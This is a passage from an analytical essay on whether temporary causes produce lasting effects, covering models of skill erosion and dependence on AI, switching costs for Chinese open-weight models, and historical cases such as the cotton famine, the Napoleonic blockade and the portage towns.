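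It has two weaknesses. First, a design that reaches the same ability later also permanently costs more, since a threefold handicap turns a $1 billion training run into a $3 billion one. In a competitive market, that may be enough to keep the weaker design from ever being built at full size. Second, the exponents may differ, in which case the gap changes with scale. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, designs with more physical symmetry built in had better exponents, so their advantage grew with computation.

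The exponents for language models are close, but small differences matter when the curves are extrapolated far. Whole-text diffusion had an exponent of 0.0659. If both curves held for another millionfold increase in computation, its handicap would shrink from 12.8 times to about 5 times. With an exponent of 0.0639, the handicap would still be about 8 times, so an error in the third decimal place changes the forecast considerably.

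A fair comparison would train each design at several budgets on the same data, with settings tuned separately for each, and then check whether the fitted curves predict the result of a much larger run. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes part of this procedure, with five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 calculations. Leading developers use more than 100,000 times the largest of these budgets, so the most important runs would be very expensive. If the curves stayed parallel or met, and models with equal loss had equal abilities, convergence would be the better explanation.

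A test of the hardware lottery should compare how many calculations each design needs and how much time and money it takes, first on current chips and then on chips designed for the rival design. Counting calculations is not enough because some take more time and money than others. If a design needs fewer calculations but costs more on every chip for sale, the hardware is holding it back.

Even if two designs were equally capable, one might be easier to inspect or correct. Gans (2024) points out in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that a leading technology can be costly to leave if it later proves harmful.

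### Changing suppliers

Users can become dependent on one company's model even if all models end up with similar abilities. A firm that changes models faces switching costs, because it has to revise its instructions, repeat its tests and security checks, and redo any fine-tuning (extra training on its own data).

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural, bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

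According to the summary of the warning in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Chinese models take several years and billions of dollars to remove once they are established. In their foreword, the chairmen use those figures to describe the general pattern that they see in Huawei and ZTE and believe is now emerging in AI. But on AI models specifically, they write that replacement "can take months of work".

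Evidence from individual companies suggests that switching models takes months rather than years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the food delivery firm DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had an obvious reason to reassure its investigators, so its estimate may be optimistic. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that Cursor, a coding platform that built its own model on a Chinese one, is considering moving away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so Cursor has an in-house substitute that most firms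 lack.

Firms have also moved towards Chinese models quickly. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is built for switching between models, so its customers are probably unusually willing to switch, and other firms may be slower.

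Price explains much of this dependence, but a low price is not lock-in. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for an American model, could pay $33,000 for a Chinese one, and would spend $400,000 on engineers to switch. The savings would cover that expense in about five months. Switching back would cost another $400,000 once, plus $967,000 more each year. If American prices fell to the Chinese level, switching back would cost only the $400,000. A firm that runs the model on its own computers would have different costs, because it pays for machines instead of tokens.

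Increasing returns could still favour Chinese suppliers as a group. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption, and counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A firm that could easily switch models might still stay with Qwen if the best tools and adapted versions are made for it.

Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could also take much longer than removing them from one firm. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The public did not learn which Chinese model Cursor's model was based on until an independent developer identified it. A government that wanted to remove such models would first have to find them, and a firm that bought its software from someone else might not know that the software contained one.

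## How a temporary cause can have a permanent effect

A few months of cheap AI could leave people dependent on it long after the price has gone back up. In 2026 several researchers built models of how this might happen. In most of them, using AI erodes the skill people need to work without it, so they are less able to do so when the old price returns. The models give precise conditions for permanent dependence, but it is much less clear whether real users meet them.

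### Two stable states

Hysteresis often comes from bistability, in which two states are stable under the same conditions. A system in a stable state returns to it after a small push. An unstable state lies between the two stable ones. The system could rest there in principle, but the slightest push would move it away.

A simple equation for a magnet shows how this works:

dy/dt = f + y − y³

Here y is the magnetisation, positive in one direction and negative in the other, and f is the strength of an outside field. With no field, y has stable resting states at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0.

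Suppose the magnet starts at −1 and we slowly raise the field. The magnetisation rises to about −0.58 as f reaches 0.385. At that point the lower stable state meets the unstable one, both disappear, and y jumps to about 1.15. When we remove the field, y settles at 1 and stays there. To bring it back to −1, we need a field below −0.385. The magnet therefore has one tipping point on the way up and another on the way down, and a graph of the round trip forms a hysteresis loop.

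A temporary field has no permanent effect if it is too weak or too short. A field of 0.3 is below the tipping point, so y returns to −1 when the field ends, however long it lasted. A field of 0.5 is above the tipping point, but y still returns to −1 if the field ends before y crosses 0.

The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in the 1880s for the behaviour of magnets. In 1986, the economists Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers used the idea to explain why European unemployment had stayed high long after the shocks that raised it. In the simplest version of their theory, employed workers bargain for wages that protect only their own jobs. People who lose their jobs also lose their influence on wages, so even a small shock changes employment permanently, without having to pass a tipping point.

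### A population that can work with or without AI

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who do a task either unaided or with AI. Unaided work pays a person's own skill s, which lies between 0 and 1. Work with AI pays everyone the same benefit b. Skill changes as follows:

ds/dt = λ_H · (1 − s) while working unaided

ds/dt = −λ_A · s while using AI

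The relearning speed λ_H and the erosion speed λ_A are both 0.2 in the main example. After five time units, a beginner who works unaided has gained 63% of full skill, and an expert who relies on AI has lost 63%.

Each person reconsiders once per time unit on average, by looking at someone chosen at random. If the other person works differently, the first copies them with probability

½ + 0.4 × (the other's payoff − own payoff)

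For example, an AI user earning 0.6 who meets an expert earning 1 gives up AI with probability 0.66. But the former user then earns only what their remaining skill is worth, which may be close to nothing.

For a large population, these rules give an equation for x, the share of people using AI:

dx/dt = 0.8 · x · (1 − x) · (b − s_H)

Here s_H is the average skill of the people who currently work unaided. AI use spreads when b is higher than s_H and shrinks when b is lower. The skill of AI users does not appear in the equation because it does not affect what they earn and so nobody can observe it.

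The model's behaviour depends on how fast skills change compared with how often people switch. Lambiotte measures this with the ratio ρ, which is twice the speed of skill change divided by the rate at which people reconsider. Here ρ is 0.4.

### Why returning is harder than adopting

In a population of experts, everyone has a skill of 1. The first AI user earns b. They attract more imitators than they lose only if b is above 1, so the threshold for adoption is 1.

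In a fully dependent population, the first person to give up AI, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts with no skill and earns nothing. Their skill grows as 1 − e^(−0.2t), but almost everyone they meet uses AI, so they soon copy someone and go back. A typical spell without AI lasts about two time units, which is too short to relearn much. Independent work spreads only if each holdout converts more than one AI user before going back. This happens when the holdout's skill, averaged over the spell, is higher than b:

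| Benefit of AI (b) | Holdout's average skill | AI users converted per holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.6 |

The threshold for return is therefore about 0.32. This matches simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 dependent users, in which the holdouts' chance of success vanished between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

When b is between 0.32 and 1, both populations are stable. At b = 0.6, everyone in the expert population earns 1 and everyone in the dependent population earns 0.6, yet neither population changes. If skills never eroded, both thresholds would be 1 and there would be no hysteresis.

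Doubling the relearning speed raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, because holdouts regain more skill before they give up. Changing the erosion speed does not move the threshold, because a dependent population has already lost its skill.

The faster skills erode, the more easily a mixed population tips into dependence. At b = 0.6, the unstable state lies at 59% AI use in the main example, 71% if skills erode half as fast, and 48% if they erode twice as fast. Retraining programmes could therefore allow a return that would otherwise be impossible, while AI tools that keep their users in practice would mainly delay the fall.

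### A temporary boost

To study temporary changes, Lambiotte adds experimentation by having people pick a way of working at random in one of every 50 decisions. This keeps a few AI users among the experts and a few unaided workers among the dependent. It also narrows the range in which both states are stable, from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

The population starts with little AI use and a benefit of b = 0.6. The benefit then jumps to 1.2, for instance because a supplier cuts its price, and later returns to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each length of boost. When the boost lasted 15 time units, every population went back to independent work. When it lasted 16, 30% of populations stayed dependent, and when it lasted 17, all of them did.

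A short boost has no permanent effect because dependence takes time to build up. At first there are few AI users to copy, and new users keep most of their skill for a while. If the boost ends at this stage, most people are still working unaided and earning more than 0.6, so the AI users copy them and relearn. After a longer boost, people who give up AI have little skill left. They lower the average payoff of unaided work, and others who see them have no reason to copy them. By then, the boost has carried the population past the unstable state, just as a long enough field carries the magnet's y past 0.

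The critical length depends on how fast skills erode. It is about 37 time units if they erode at a quarter of the usual speed and 11 if they erode four times as fast. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, 16 time units would be nearly four months.

In these simulations, "permanent" means that the effect was still present when Lambiotte checked the populations 400 time units after the boost. That would be almost eight years if each unit is a week. In a finite population, a long enough run of chance events would eventually end the effect.

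In the model, lag can also easily look like hysteresis. When b rose and fell very slowly, AI use passed 50% at b = 0.86 on the way up and at 0.45 on the way down, close to the true tipping points. When b changed about 30 times faster, the two values were 1.11 and 0.19. The loop became more than twice as wide only because people and skills could not keep up. On the weekly scale, the faster rise takes about two years, so someone measuring a real loop over a few years of rapid change in AI could greatly overestimate the hysteresis.

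### Same averages, opposite outcomes

Two populations can have the same level of AI use and the same average skill but end up in opposite states. Imagine two towns of 1,000 people at b = 0.6. In each town 700 people use AI, and 600 people are experts while the rest have no skill:

| | Experts among the 300 unaided workers | Experts among the 700 AI users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 300 | 300 | Everyone returns to unaided work |
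| Second town | 120 | 480 | Everyone ends up using AI |

In the first town, unaided workers earn 1 on average, so AI users start to copy them. In the second, unaided workers earn only 0.4, less than AI users earn, so they switch to AI. Most of the second town's experts use AI. Nobody can see their skill, and it is declining. In Lambiotte's simulations of this case, a unit of skill influenced the outcome about three times as much when an unaided worker held it as when an AI user did.

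A survey that recorded only the share of AI users and the average test score would give the same results for these towns. To distinguish them, it would also have to record who had the skill and how unequally it was spread among unaided workers.

### When crowding removes the loop

AI-assisted work may lose value as it becomes more common, because many people produce similar results with the same tools. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) represents this crowding by setting AI's payoff to b − c·x, where x is the share of people using AI. In the paper's main example c is 0.25, so the payoff is 0.25 lower when everyone uses AI than it was for the first user.

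As AI use spreads, people lose skill, so unaided work yields less, but crowding makes AI-assisted work yield less too. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone has the average skill, the population tips into AI use at b = 0.925 and tips back at b = 0.325.

Hysteresis exists in this version only if

G > 8m, where G = 1 − η − c

Here η is the skill that people keep however long they use AI, and m is the rate at which they switch for no particular reason. The condition comes from asking what benefit would hold AI use steady at each level x. That benefit is

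b = 1 − G·x − m · (1/x − 1/(1 − x))

If b always rises with x, each benefit corresponds to only one level of use, so there can be no loop. The slope of b against x is m · (1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²) − G. It is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 8m − G, so the curve bends back on itself only if G is greater than 8m. In the main example, G is 0.75 and 8m is 0.016, so the condition holds easily.

The loop is much narrower when each person has their own skill level. People who work unaided have been practising, so they are more skilled than average and unaided work stays more attractive. Frigerio and colleagues show that this changes G to (1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c. With ρ close to 1, the tipping points move to about 0.96 and 0.79, and the loop disappears when ρ is about 2.8. By the same formula, there would be no loop at a ρ of 1 if AI users always kept about 47% of full skill.

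Even without the loop, not everyone stays skilled. When people rarely switch between using AI and working unaided, the population divides into skilled workers who don't use AI and AI users who can do little alone.

More varied AI output also makes dependence harder to leave, because it reduces crowding. When Frigerio and colleagues lowered c from 0.25 to 0.10, the tipping point for return fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while the tipping point for adoption hardly changed.

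### One user or one team

Hysteresis can also occur without anyone to imitate. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models a single user whose competence and reliance on a tool change together. Competence grows with the steps the user does and decays with the steps the tool does. Reliance grows when the tool is available and the user's competence has fallen below a threshold.

In this model, a tool's availability runs from 0 to 1. At 0.6, the user's competence can settle at either 0.99 or 0.19, with an unstable state between them at 0.67. Above about 0.87 the competent state disappears, and a user who has lost it recovers only when availability drops below about 0.38. A beginner becomes dependent at any availability above 0.38, so at 0.6 someone who learns arithmetic before getting a calculator keeps the skill, while someone who gets the calculator first never acquires it.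 These results assume that the user can learn to reproduce the tool's workings, as with a map or an abacus. With a tool whose workings are hidden, such as satellite navigation, even experts lose their skill in the model.

Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skills decay as strong, but the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. That indirect evidence comes from airline pilots who get little practice flying by hand, lose confidence and then rely on the autopilot even more.

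Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, uses a single quantity z for the ability of a worker, firm or team to deal with unfamiliar problems. With Battu's example values, it follows

dz/dt = 4 · e · z² · (1 − z) − (1 − e) · z

where e = 0.85 − 0.6a is the amount of independent exploration and a is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1. Above a = 0.583, exploration is too low to maintain any level of ability, and z falls towards zero. If it falls far enough, it does not recover even when AI use returns to zero.

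Ability must fall very far before the loss becomes permanent. When AI use ends, this equation has an unstable state at z = 0.046, so ability recovers if even 5% of it is left. Permanent loss also depends on the z² in the first term, which gives a team with a tenth of full ability only a hundredth of the benefit from exploring. If the term contained z instead, any remaining ability would grow back. Battu justifies the z² by arguing that people rebuild a skill with the help of mentors, routines and earlier knowledge. This seems more plausible for a team that has lost its last experienced member than for one person who is out of practice.

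Battu's and Lambiotte's models also differ in what prevents recovery. In Battu's model, a team that has passed the threshold cannot recover through ordinary practice and needs outside help to rebuild its ability. In Lambiotte's model, anyone who worked unaided for long enough would become an expert again, but most people give up too soon.

### Whether hysteresis needs skill loss

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) states a theorem about a class of financial-market models in which investors choose between AI and human judgement. In these models, the AI systems make correlated errors, trading moves prices, and AI becomes more attractive as more investors use it. According to the theorem, if the investors' skills and other characteristics never change, the market's state depends only on present conditions, and the tipping point for adopting AI is the same as the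 one for returning to human judgement. A temporary cause can therefore have a permanent effect in these models only if it produces a lasting change in the investors, such as skill loss.

This conclusion looks too strong. Meng and Chen also find that, even without skill loss, the same conditions can support two stable levels of AI use, and history normally decides which one the market is in. Suppose every fund manager fears being fired for doing something different from the rest. A temporary subsidy could move them all to AI, and after it ended none would want to be the first to leave, even though all had kept their skills. The theorem would hold if something other than history, such as a regulator, always chose the same level.

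Skill loss is essential for lock-in in Lambiotte's model because nothing else in the model rewards people for doing what others do. Where AI has increasing returns, as the technologies in Arthur's model did, those returns can produce lock-in without skill loss.

Meng and Chen also simulated a market with skill loss, in which the move to AI took about 8 years and the return took more than 15. This difference in speed is not evidence of hysteresis, because a market that eventually returns to its old state, however slowly, shows only lag.

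### How much depends on the assumptions

The population models assume that AI is worth the same to users at every skill level, but an expert may give better instructions and notice more mistakes. In that case, people who lose skill also get less from AI, so relying on it becomes less attractive. Lambiotte tested this by adding a fraction of the user's skill to AI's payoff in a version with mild crowding. The range of b in which both states are stable was 0.24 wide without the addition, 0.14 with a fifth of the user's skill added and 0.05 with two-fifths. If experts get much more out of AI than beginners do, this kind of hysteresis could be negligible.

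People in Lambiotte's model also never plan ahead. If an AI user with no skill at b = 0.6 stopped using AI and persisted, their skill would pass 0.6 after about 4.6 time units, and they would make up their losses after about 11, which is under three months on the weekly scale. From then on they would earn up to 0.4 more per time unit than before. The population stays trapped only because people judge by what others earn today. An employer could profit by paying staff to retrain, much as Liebowitz and Margolis expected someone to profit from leaving an inferior technology. The trap is more plausible where skills take years to rebuild or where employers fear that retrained staff will leave.

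Lambiotte and Battu did not fit their models to data. Frigerio and colleagues suggest how researchers could measure ρ, which is 0.69 times the period for which people typically keep to one way of working, divided by the half-life of an unused skill. Krakauer estimates this half-life at about 48 days for cognitive skills. A ρ of 0.4 would then mean that people keep to one way of working for about a month, and the 2.8 at which the loop disappears would mean just over six months. But the half-life measures the speed of forgetting, whereas the speed of relearning sets the return threshold, and the two may differ.

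Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to fit a related population model, in which human ability collapses once AI reaches roughly 85% of expert performance. In each of four fields, including medicine and aviation, they set one forgetting rate to match one observed decline. They acknowledge that this left no data to test the model.

Fitting the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 gave a learning rate of 0.013, presumably per year, which is implausibly low.

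At that rate, a population that had lost all its mathematics would need about 350 years of unaided practice to regain half of it, but children learn the subject from almost nothing in about ten years of school. Dependence is nearly permanent in the model partly because its learning rate is too slow to describe how people learn.

The return threshold matters only if AI's benefit can fall. If b rises above 1 and stays there, everyone ends up using AI whether the threshold is 0.32 or 0.9, and in Lambiotte's model everyone earns more than an unaided expert. But b is the value of AI-assisted work after costs, compared with an expert's unaided work, so it could fall even though AI systems rarely become less capable. This could happen if suppliers raised their prices, if a government banned a popular model, or if the work changed to something that AI does badly. Firms that run a downloaded model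 on their own computers have some protection, since no supplier can raise its price or take it away.

In Lambiotte's model, only a moderate fall in b would trap people. If b dropped from 1.2 to 0.6, they would keep using AI although they would eventually earn more without it. If AI disappeared altogether, b would be 0, which is below any return threshold. People would earn very little at first, but they would have to practise, and on the weekly scale they would regain most of their skill within two months. In Battu's model, even losing AI altogether would not help a team whose ability had fallen below the threshold.

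## What happened to cities, industries and workers after the cause was gone

The models of lasting dependence on AI remain largely untested, but history offers many cases in which a powerful cause ended. Economists study these cases as natural experiments, in which an event affected some places but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the places' prospects. The unaffected places show roughly what would have happened without the event, so if the affected places never catch up with them, a temporary cause has had a lasting effect.

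### A cotton shortage, a blockade and a divided country

In 1861 the cotton industry was Britain's largest manufacturing employer, and most of its raw cotton came from the American South. The American Civil War (1861–1865) cut off that supply, and production fell by as much as half. Imports recovered quickly after the war, and by 1876 the price of cotton had returned to its pre-war level. *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in Urban Economies* (Hanlon, 2017) found that the shortage slowed the growth of cotton cities only temporarily but had a lasting effect on their size.

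An earlier version, Hanlon (2016), compares ten cotton cities with 36 other English cities, and then with only the eight that depended on other textiles such as wool, linen or silk. The cotton cities grew by 20–22% in each of the two decades before the war. Between 1861 and 1871, their growth fell by 8 to 14 percentage points relative to the comparison cities. Their growth then returned to its old rate but did not exceed it, and the cities had still not caught up in 1901, 36 years after the war ended.

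A return to normal growth does not undo such a loss. Suppose a city of 100,000 people usually grows by 21% per decade but grows by only 11% in the 1860s. In 1871 it has 111,000 inhabitants instead of 121,000. If it then grows by 21% per decade again, it has 197,000 in 1901 instead of 214,000, which is still 8% fewer.

Unemployment, by contrast, did not last. By 1866 the cotton towns had no more able-bodied people seeking poor relief than in 1860, partly because people had moved away. The number of people born in the cotton region but living elsewhere in England rose by about 21,000 in the 1860s, compared with 1,600 in the 1850s. Many of them went to nearby Yorkshire, where the wool industry was doing well. Migration into the cotton region almost stopped. Because other cities gained from these moves, the measured gap between them and the cotton cities overstates how much the cotton cities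 lost.

Hanlon points out that these findings fit random growth as well as they fit models with several stable states, so they do not show that the cotton cities had two stable sizes. Under this kind of random growth, a city's growth rate does not depend on its size, so the city does not tend to return to its earlier path after a bad decade, and every shock has a permanent effect. A mild cotton shortage would then have had a small permanent effect, whereas in a city with a tipping point it would have had no permanent effect. Because the cotton shortage was a single large shock, we cannot use it to tell which explanation is right.

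Half a century earlier, the Napoleonic Wars had helped the cotton industry in northern France. Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods, but smugglers still brought them in through Spain and the Mediterranean. The route from Britain to northern France became much longer, while the route to the south changed much less, so the wars protected northern cotton spinners from British competition far more than southern ones. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions built up more mechanised spinning and still had more of it decades later.

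In a 2015 version of the study, Juhász compared 88 departments (districts) of the French Empire. Their average effective distance from London, measured in kilometres of overland transport, rose from 379 to 1,055. Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanised spindles in the empire grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, with the largest increases along the English Channel. Each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

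That growth roughly matches the growth of the whole French industry, so it isn't evidence of an accelerating advantage. The industry had about 1 million spindles in 1812 within France's later borders, 3 million in 1840 and almost 5 million in 1887. A department that kept its share would have had about three spindles in 1840 and five in 1887 for every one it had in 1812. The blockade apparently changed the regions' shares, which then stayed roughly constant, much as the share of red balls settles in Pólya's urn.

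Departments that had more spinning because of the blockade had higher industrial value added per person (the value of output minus the cost of materials) in 1860, but Juhász found no detectable difference from 1896 onwards. An industry can therefore stay where a temporary cause put it without keeping the region richer.

Whether the protection really ended is also debatable. Peace reopened the old trade routes and removed the north's special protection, but tariffs then shielded the whole country. Because the tariffs covered both north and south, comparing the two regions is still informative, but it cannot show that the northern mills would have survived free trade. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the economic-history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) finds the backwardness of the French cotton industry around 1860 striking and suspects that continued protection contributed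 to it. But tariffs at home do not help a firm win customers abroad, and cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828.

The American Economic Association's summary *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) attributes the north's success to practical knowledge that spinners could gain only by running the machines. In it, Juhász warns against applying the result to the present, because multinational firms can now move technology and skilled people around the world much more easily.

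Of these cases, the cause lasted longest for Germany's airports. Berlin was Germany's main air hub before the Second World War. The country's division left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany, and Frankfurt became the main hub instead. In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011) treated division and reunification as a natural experiment and compared Germany with other European countries. They found no sign that the hub was returning to Berlin after 1990. In 2002, Frankfurt handled about a third of Germany's air passengers and Berlin less than a tenth.

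A hub has increasing returns, because each additional route gives passengers on all the others one more connection. An airline that moved to Berlin alone would have lost those connections. But the case is less conclusive than it seems, because it concerns a single hub and reunification did not restore the conditions of 1938. Eastern Germany was much poorer than the west, and Frankfurt had become the country's banking centre. Redding and colleagues argue that such local differences do not account for the hub's move from Berlin to Frankfurt.

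### Towns whose waterfalls no longer mattered

Many towns in the eastern United States began where rapids blocked a river. Boats had to stop there, and people carried the cargo overland to calmer water, a practice called portage. Merchants, warehouses and banks followed. Richmond in Virginia grew up this way at the falls of the James River, where boats carrying tobacco from inland farms met ocean-going ships. Canals and railways later made the stop unnecessary.

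*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) examines what became of such places. Its main sample uses the fall line, a geological boundary in the South and Mid-Atlantic where rivers drop to the coastal plain. In each river basin, it compares areas within 15 miles of where a river crosses the fall line to areas farther away. In 2000, about a century after the river trade had died out, counties near a crossing were still about two and a half times as densely populated as similar counties elsewhere.

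The details fit the explanation well. Crossings with more land upstream, and so more farmers who once needed a market, have larger cities today. The Mississippi, which carries so much water that it has no rapids where it crosses the line, has no city there.

Relative to other counties, these towns were about 1.6 times as densely populated in 1950–2000 as they had been in 1790–1870. Since about 1930 they have grown like other places of similar density. If their size were a fading remnant of the old river trade, they should have grown more slowly. This rules out a short lag in adjusting to the loss of that trade, but not a decline too slow to show within a century.

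### Cities that recovered from bombing

Japanese cities suffered a far more violent shock than Lancashire did. In the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared heavily and lightly bombed places among 114 cities, adjusting for each city's pre-war growth rate. The typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years. Nagasaki was back on its pre-war growth path by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975.

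Bleakley and Lin cite studies that found similar recoveries after wars in Germany and Vietnam, and after yellow fever and cholera epidemics in American cities.

Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting features of a location largely determine a city's size. But their result does not rule out more than one stable state, because even the bombing may have been too weak or too brief to push the cities past a tipping point. In a later study, they looked for such states in the cities' industries and found no evidence of them either.

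### When neighbouring places count as one

The economist Morgan Kelly questions whether many findings of persistence are statistically sound. Most studies of this kind treat each place as independent evidence, but neighbouring places share weather, soil, roads and customs. If one town is richer than the study's formula predicts, the next town probably is too. Statisticians call this spatial correlation in the errors.

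Suppose a study covers 100 towns, ten in each of ten regions, and towns in the same region share both the same exposure to a historical event and the same error. The study effectively has ten independent observations, and its true standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times what the usual formula gives. Researchers often divide an estimate by its standard error and treat a result above 2 as significant. After the correction, a ratio of 4 would fall to 1.3, which chance could easily produce. If the errors within a region had a correlation of only 0.5, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.7.

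In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly generated maps of random noise in which nearby points had similar values. One map often appeared to explain another with high statistical significance, even though the two were unrelated. Kelly then reanalysed 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

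Defenders of such studies reply that showing noise could have produced a result does not show that it did. They add that researchers can widen their margins of error to allow for similarities between neighbouring places, though they must then decide how far those similarities extend. Researchers can also run the same test on places or industries that the event should not have affected. And they can study changes over time, which removes fixed regional differences but not regional differences in growth.

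Bleakley and Lin's study has the form that Kelly criticises, because it uses an old feature of the landscape to explain today's population, but it has good defences. The rapids lie on dozens of separate rivers, and smooth regional noise would rarely produce a population peak at each set of rapids. Bleakley and Lin treated each river basin as one cluster and tried several other corrections. They also tested false portage sites further inland on the same rivers and found a smaller effect that chance could explain.

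The criticism is more serious for the cotton cities, which all lie in one corner of England. Hanlon allowed for correlation between cities up to 100 kilometres apart, which generally made the margins of error smaller. But a regional event in the 1860s, unrelated to cotton, could still have affected all ten cities at once, so Hanlon also treated them as a single region and compared it with a weighted mix of other regions. The cotton region's growth fell short by more than any other region's in this test, but with so few regions the confidence level is only 87.5%, below the usual 95%. The evidence that people moved to Yorkshire greatly strengthens the case that the cotton shortage was the cause.

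Juhász's study may be the most exposed to correlation between nearby places. The blockade lengthened the trade route from London most in the north-west of the French Empire, and the effect declined fairly smoothly towards the south-east, so anything else that favoured the north-west could look like an effect of the blockade. Juhász allowed for correlation only up to half a degree, or about 55 kilometres, while a typical French department is roughly 80 kilometres across, so the correction covers few pairs of neighbours. However, Juhász reports that a longer range made some of the margins of error smaller. The long-run estimates are also weakened because the blockade generally predicts the number of spindles in 1812 less strongly than a common rule of thumb requires.

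Wool spinning and leather tanning did not shift towards the protected regions, though they probably would have if the north had simply been doing better. The evidence that the blockade affected where the mills stood in 1812 is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact number of spindles that followed.

Kelly's criticism hardly affects the airport study, which depends more on one country's history than on a comparison of many neighbouring places. It also does little to weaken Davis and Weinstein's result, because the criticism is mainly about false findings of persistence, and they found recovery.

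### What separates recovery from persistence

Economists have proposed several reasons why some shocks leave a mark and others do not. The cases differ in ways that help to test them:

| Event | Duration | Position of rival places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Japan | Mostly under a year | Most of the largest cities also burned | Recovery |
| Cotton shortage | About 4 years | Wool towns nearby were growing | Cotton cities stayed smaller |
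| Napoleonic Wars | About 10 years | Southern mills had much less protection | Spinning stayed in the north |
| Division of Germany | Over 40 years | Frankfurt built up a hub | The hub stayed in Frankfurt |
| End of portage | Permanent | Other sites lost a disadvantage | Portage towns stayed large |

The shortest shock in the table is the only one that ended in full recovery, as models with a critical length would predict. But the American Civil War is a counterexample, which suggests that a shock's length matters less than what people do while it lasts. The four years of war had a lasting effect on cities in Lancashire, where no fighting took place, but apparently little on the places that suffered the damage. A study by Paskoff, which Bleakley and Lin cite, found that wartime destruction in the United States made little difference to the amount of capital that places had afterwards.

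**Surviving natural advantages.** Hanlon suggests that Japan's mountains leave few good sites for a large city, so people had to return to the old ones, whereas an unemployed English spinner could find a similar town nearby. American cities hit by epidemics also fit this explanation, because the rapids were still useful at the time. The recovery of bombed German cities fits less well, since much of Germany is flat. Natural advantages also cannot explain why portage towns stayed large after losing theirs.

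Sunk investment may keep people in a place because they cannot move its houses, railways and factories. If this sustained the portage towns, they should have had unusually many old buildings or more infrastructure than other places of their size. Bleakley and Lin found neither. In 1990, fewer than 15% of the houses in portage counties were more than 50 years old, compared with 20% in the other counties. The French case is also evidence against this explanation, because early spinning machines lasted only about ten years, so those of 1812 had worn out long before 1887. In Japan, people came back even though the bombs had destroyed the buildings, but streets, railway routes and land ownership had survived. Runways and terminals may have helped to keep the hub in Frankfurt.

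One explanation is coordination. Firms want to be near customers, suppliers and workers, who want to be near firms too. Everyone therefore benefits from choosing the same place, and the obvious choice is where people already are or where they expect others to go. This explains why towns beside river rapids lasted after the rapids stopped mattering, and why airlines stayed in Frankfurt. It also explains Hiroshima's recovery, if survivors and investors expected the city to recover and most of its large rivals were in ruins too. On this account, a temporary shock has a lasting effect when it gives people time to build an alternative elsewhere.

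Coordination fits all five cases, but partly because it can explain either recovery or persistence, depending on what we assume people expected. Land prices would provide a stricter test. If investors in 1946 paid nearly as much for a burnt-out plot in central Hiroshima as for a similar plot in an undamaged city, they expected Hiroshima to recover. If the land was almost worthless and the city recovered anyway, something other than expectations brought people back.

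Japan's cities and the portage towns also have in common that they stayed where they were after a major upheaval, even though one case is labeled "recovery" and the other "persistence." Economists disagree about whether geography or history kept them there, but either way an established city is very hard to move.

### Telephone operators who lost their jobs to a machine

A town can recover even if many of its workers do not. In the early 20th century, telephone operators connected calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic switching in more than half of the American network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched early with cities that still used operators.

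Automation eliminated most operators' jobs in a city, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them. Office work, such as typing, and lower-paid service jobs grew enough to make up for the loss. New workers, who are a main concern in debates about AI and employment, adapted relatively well in this case.

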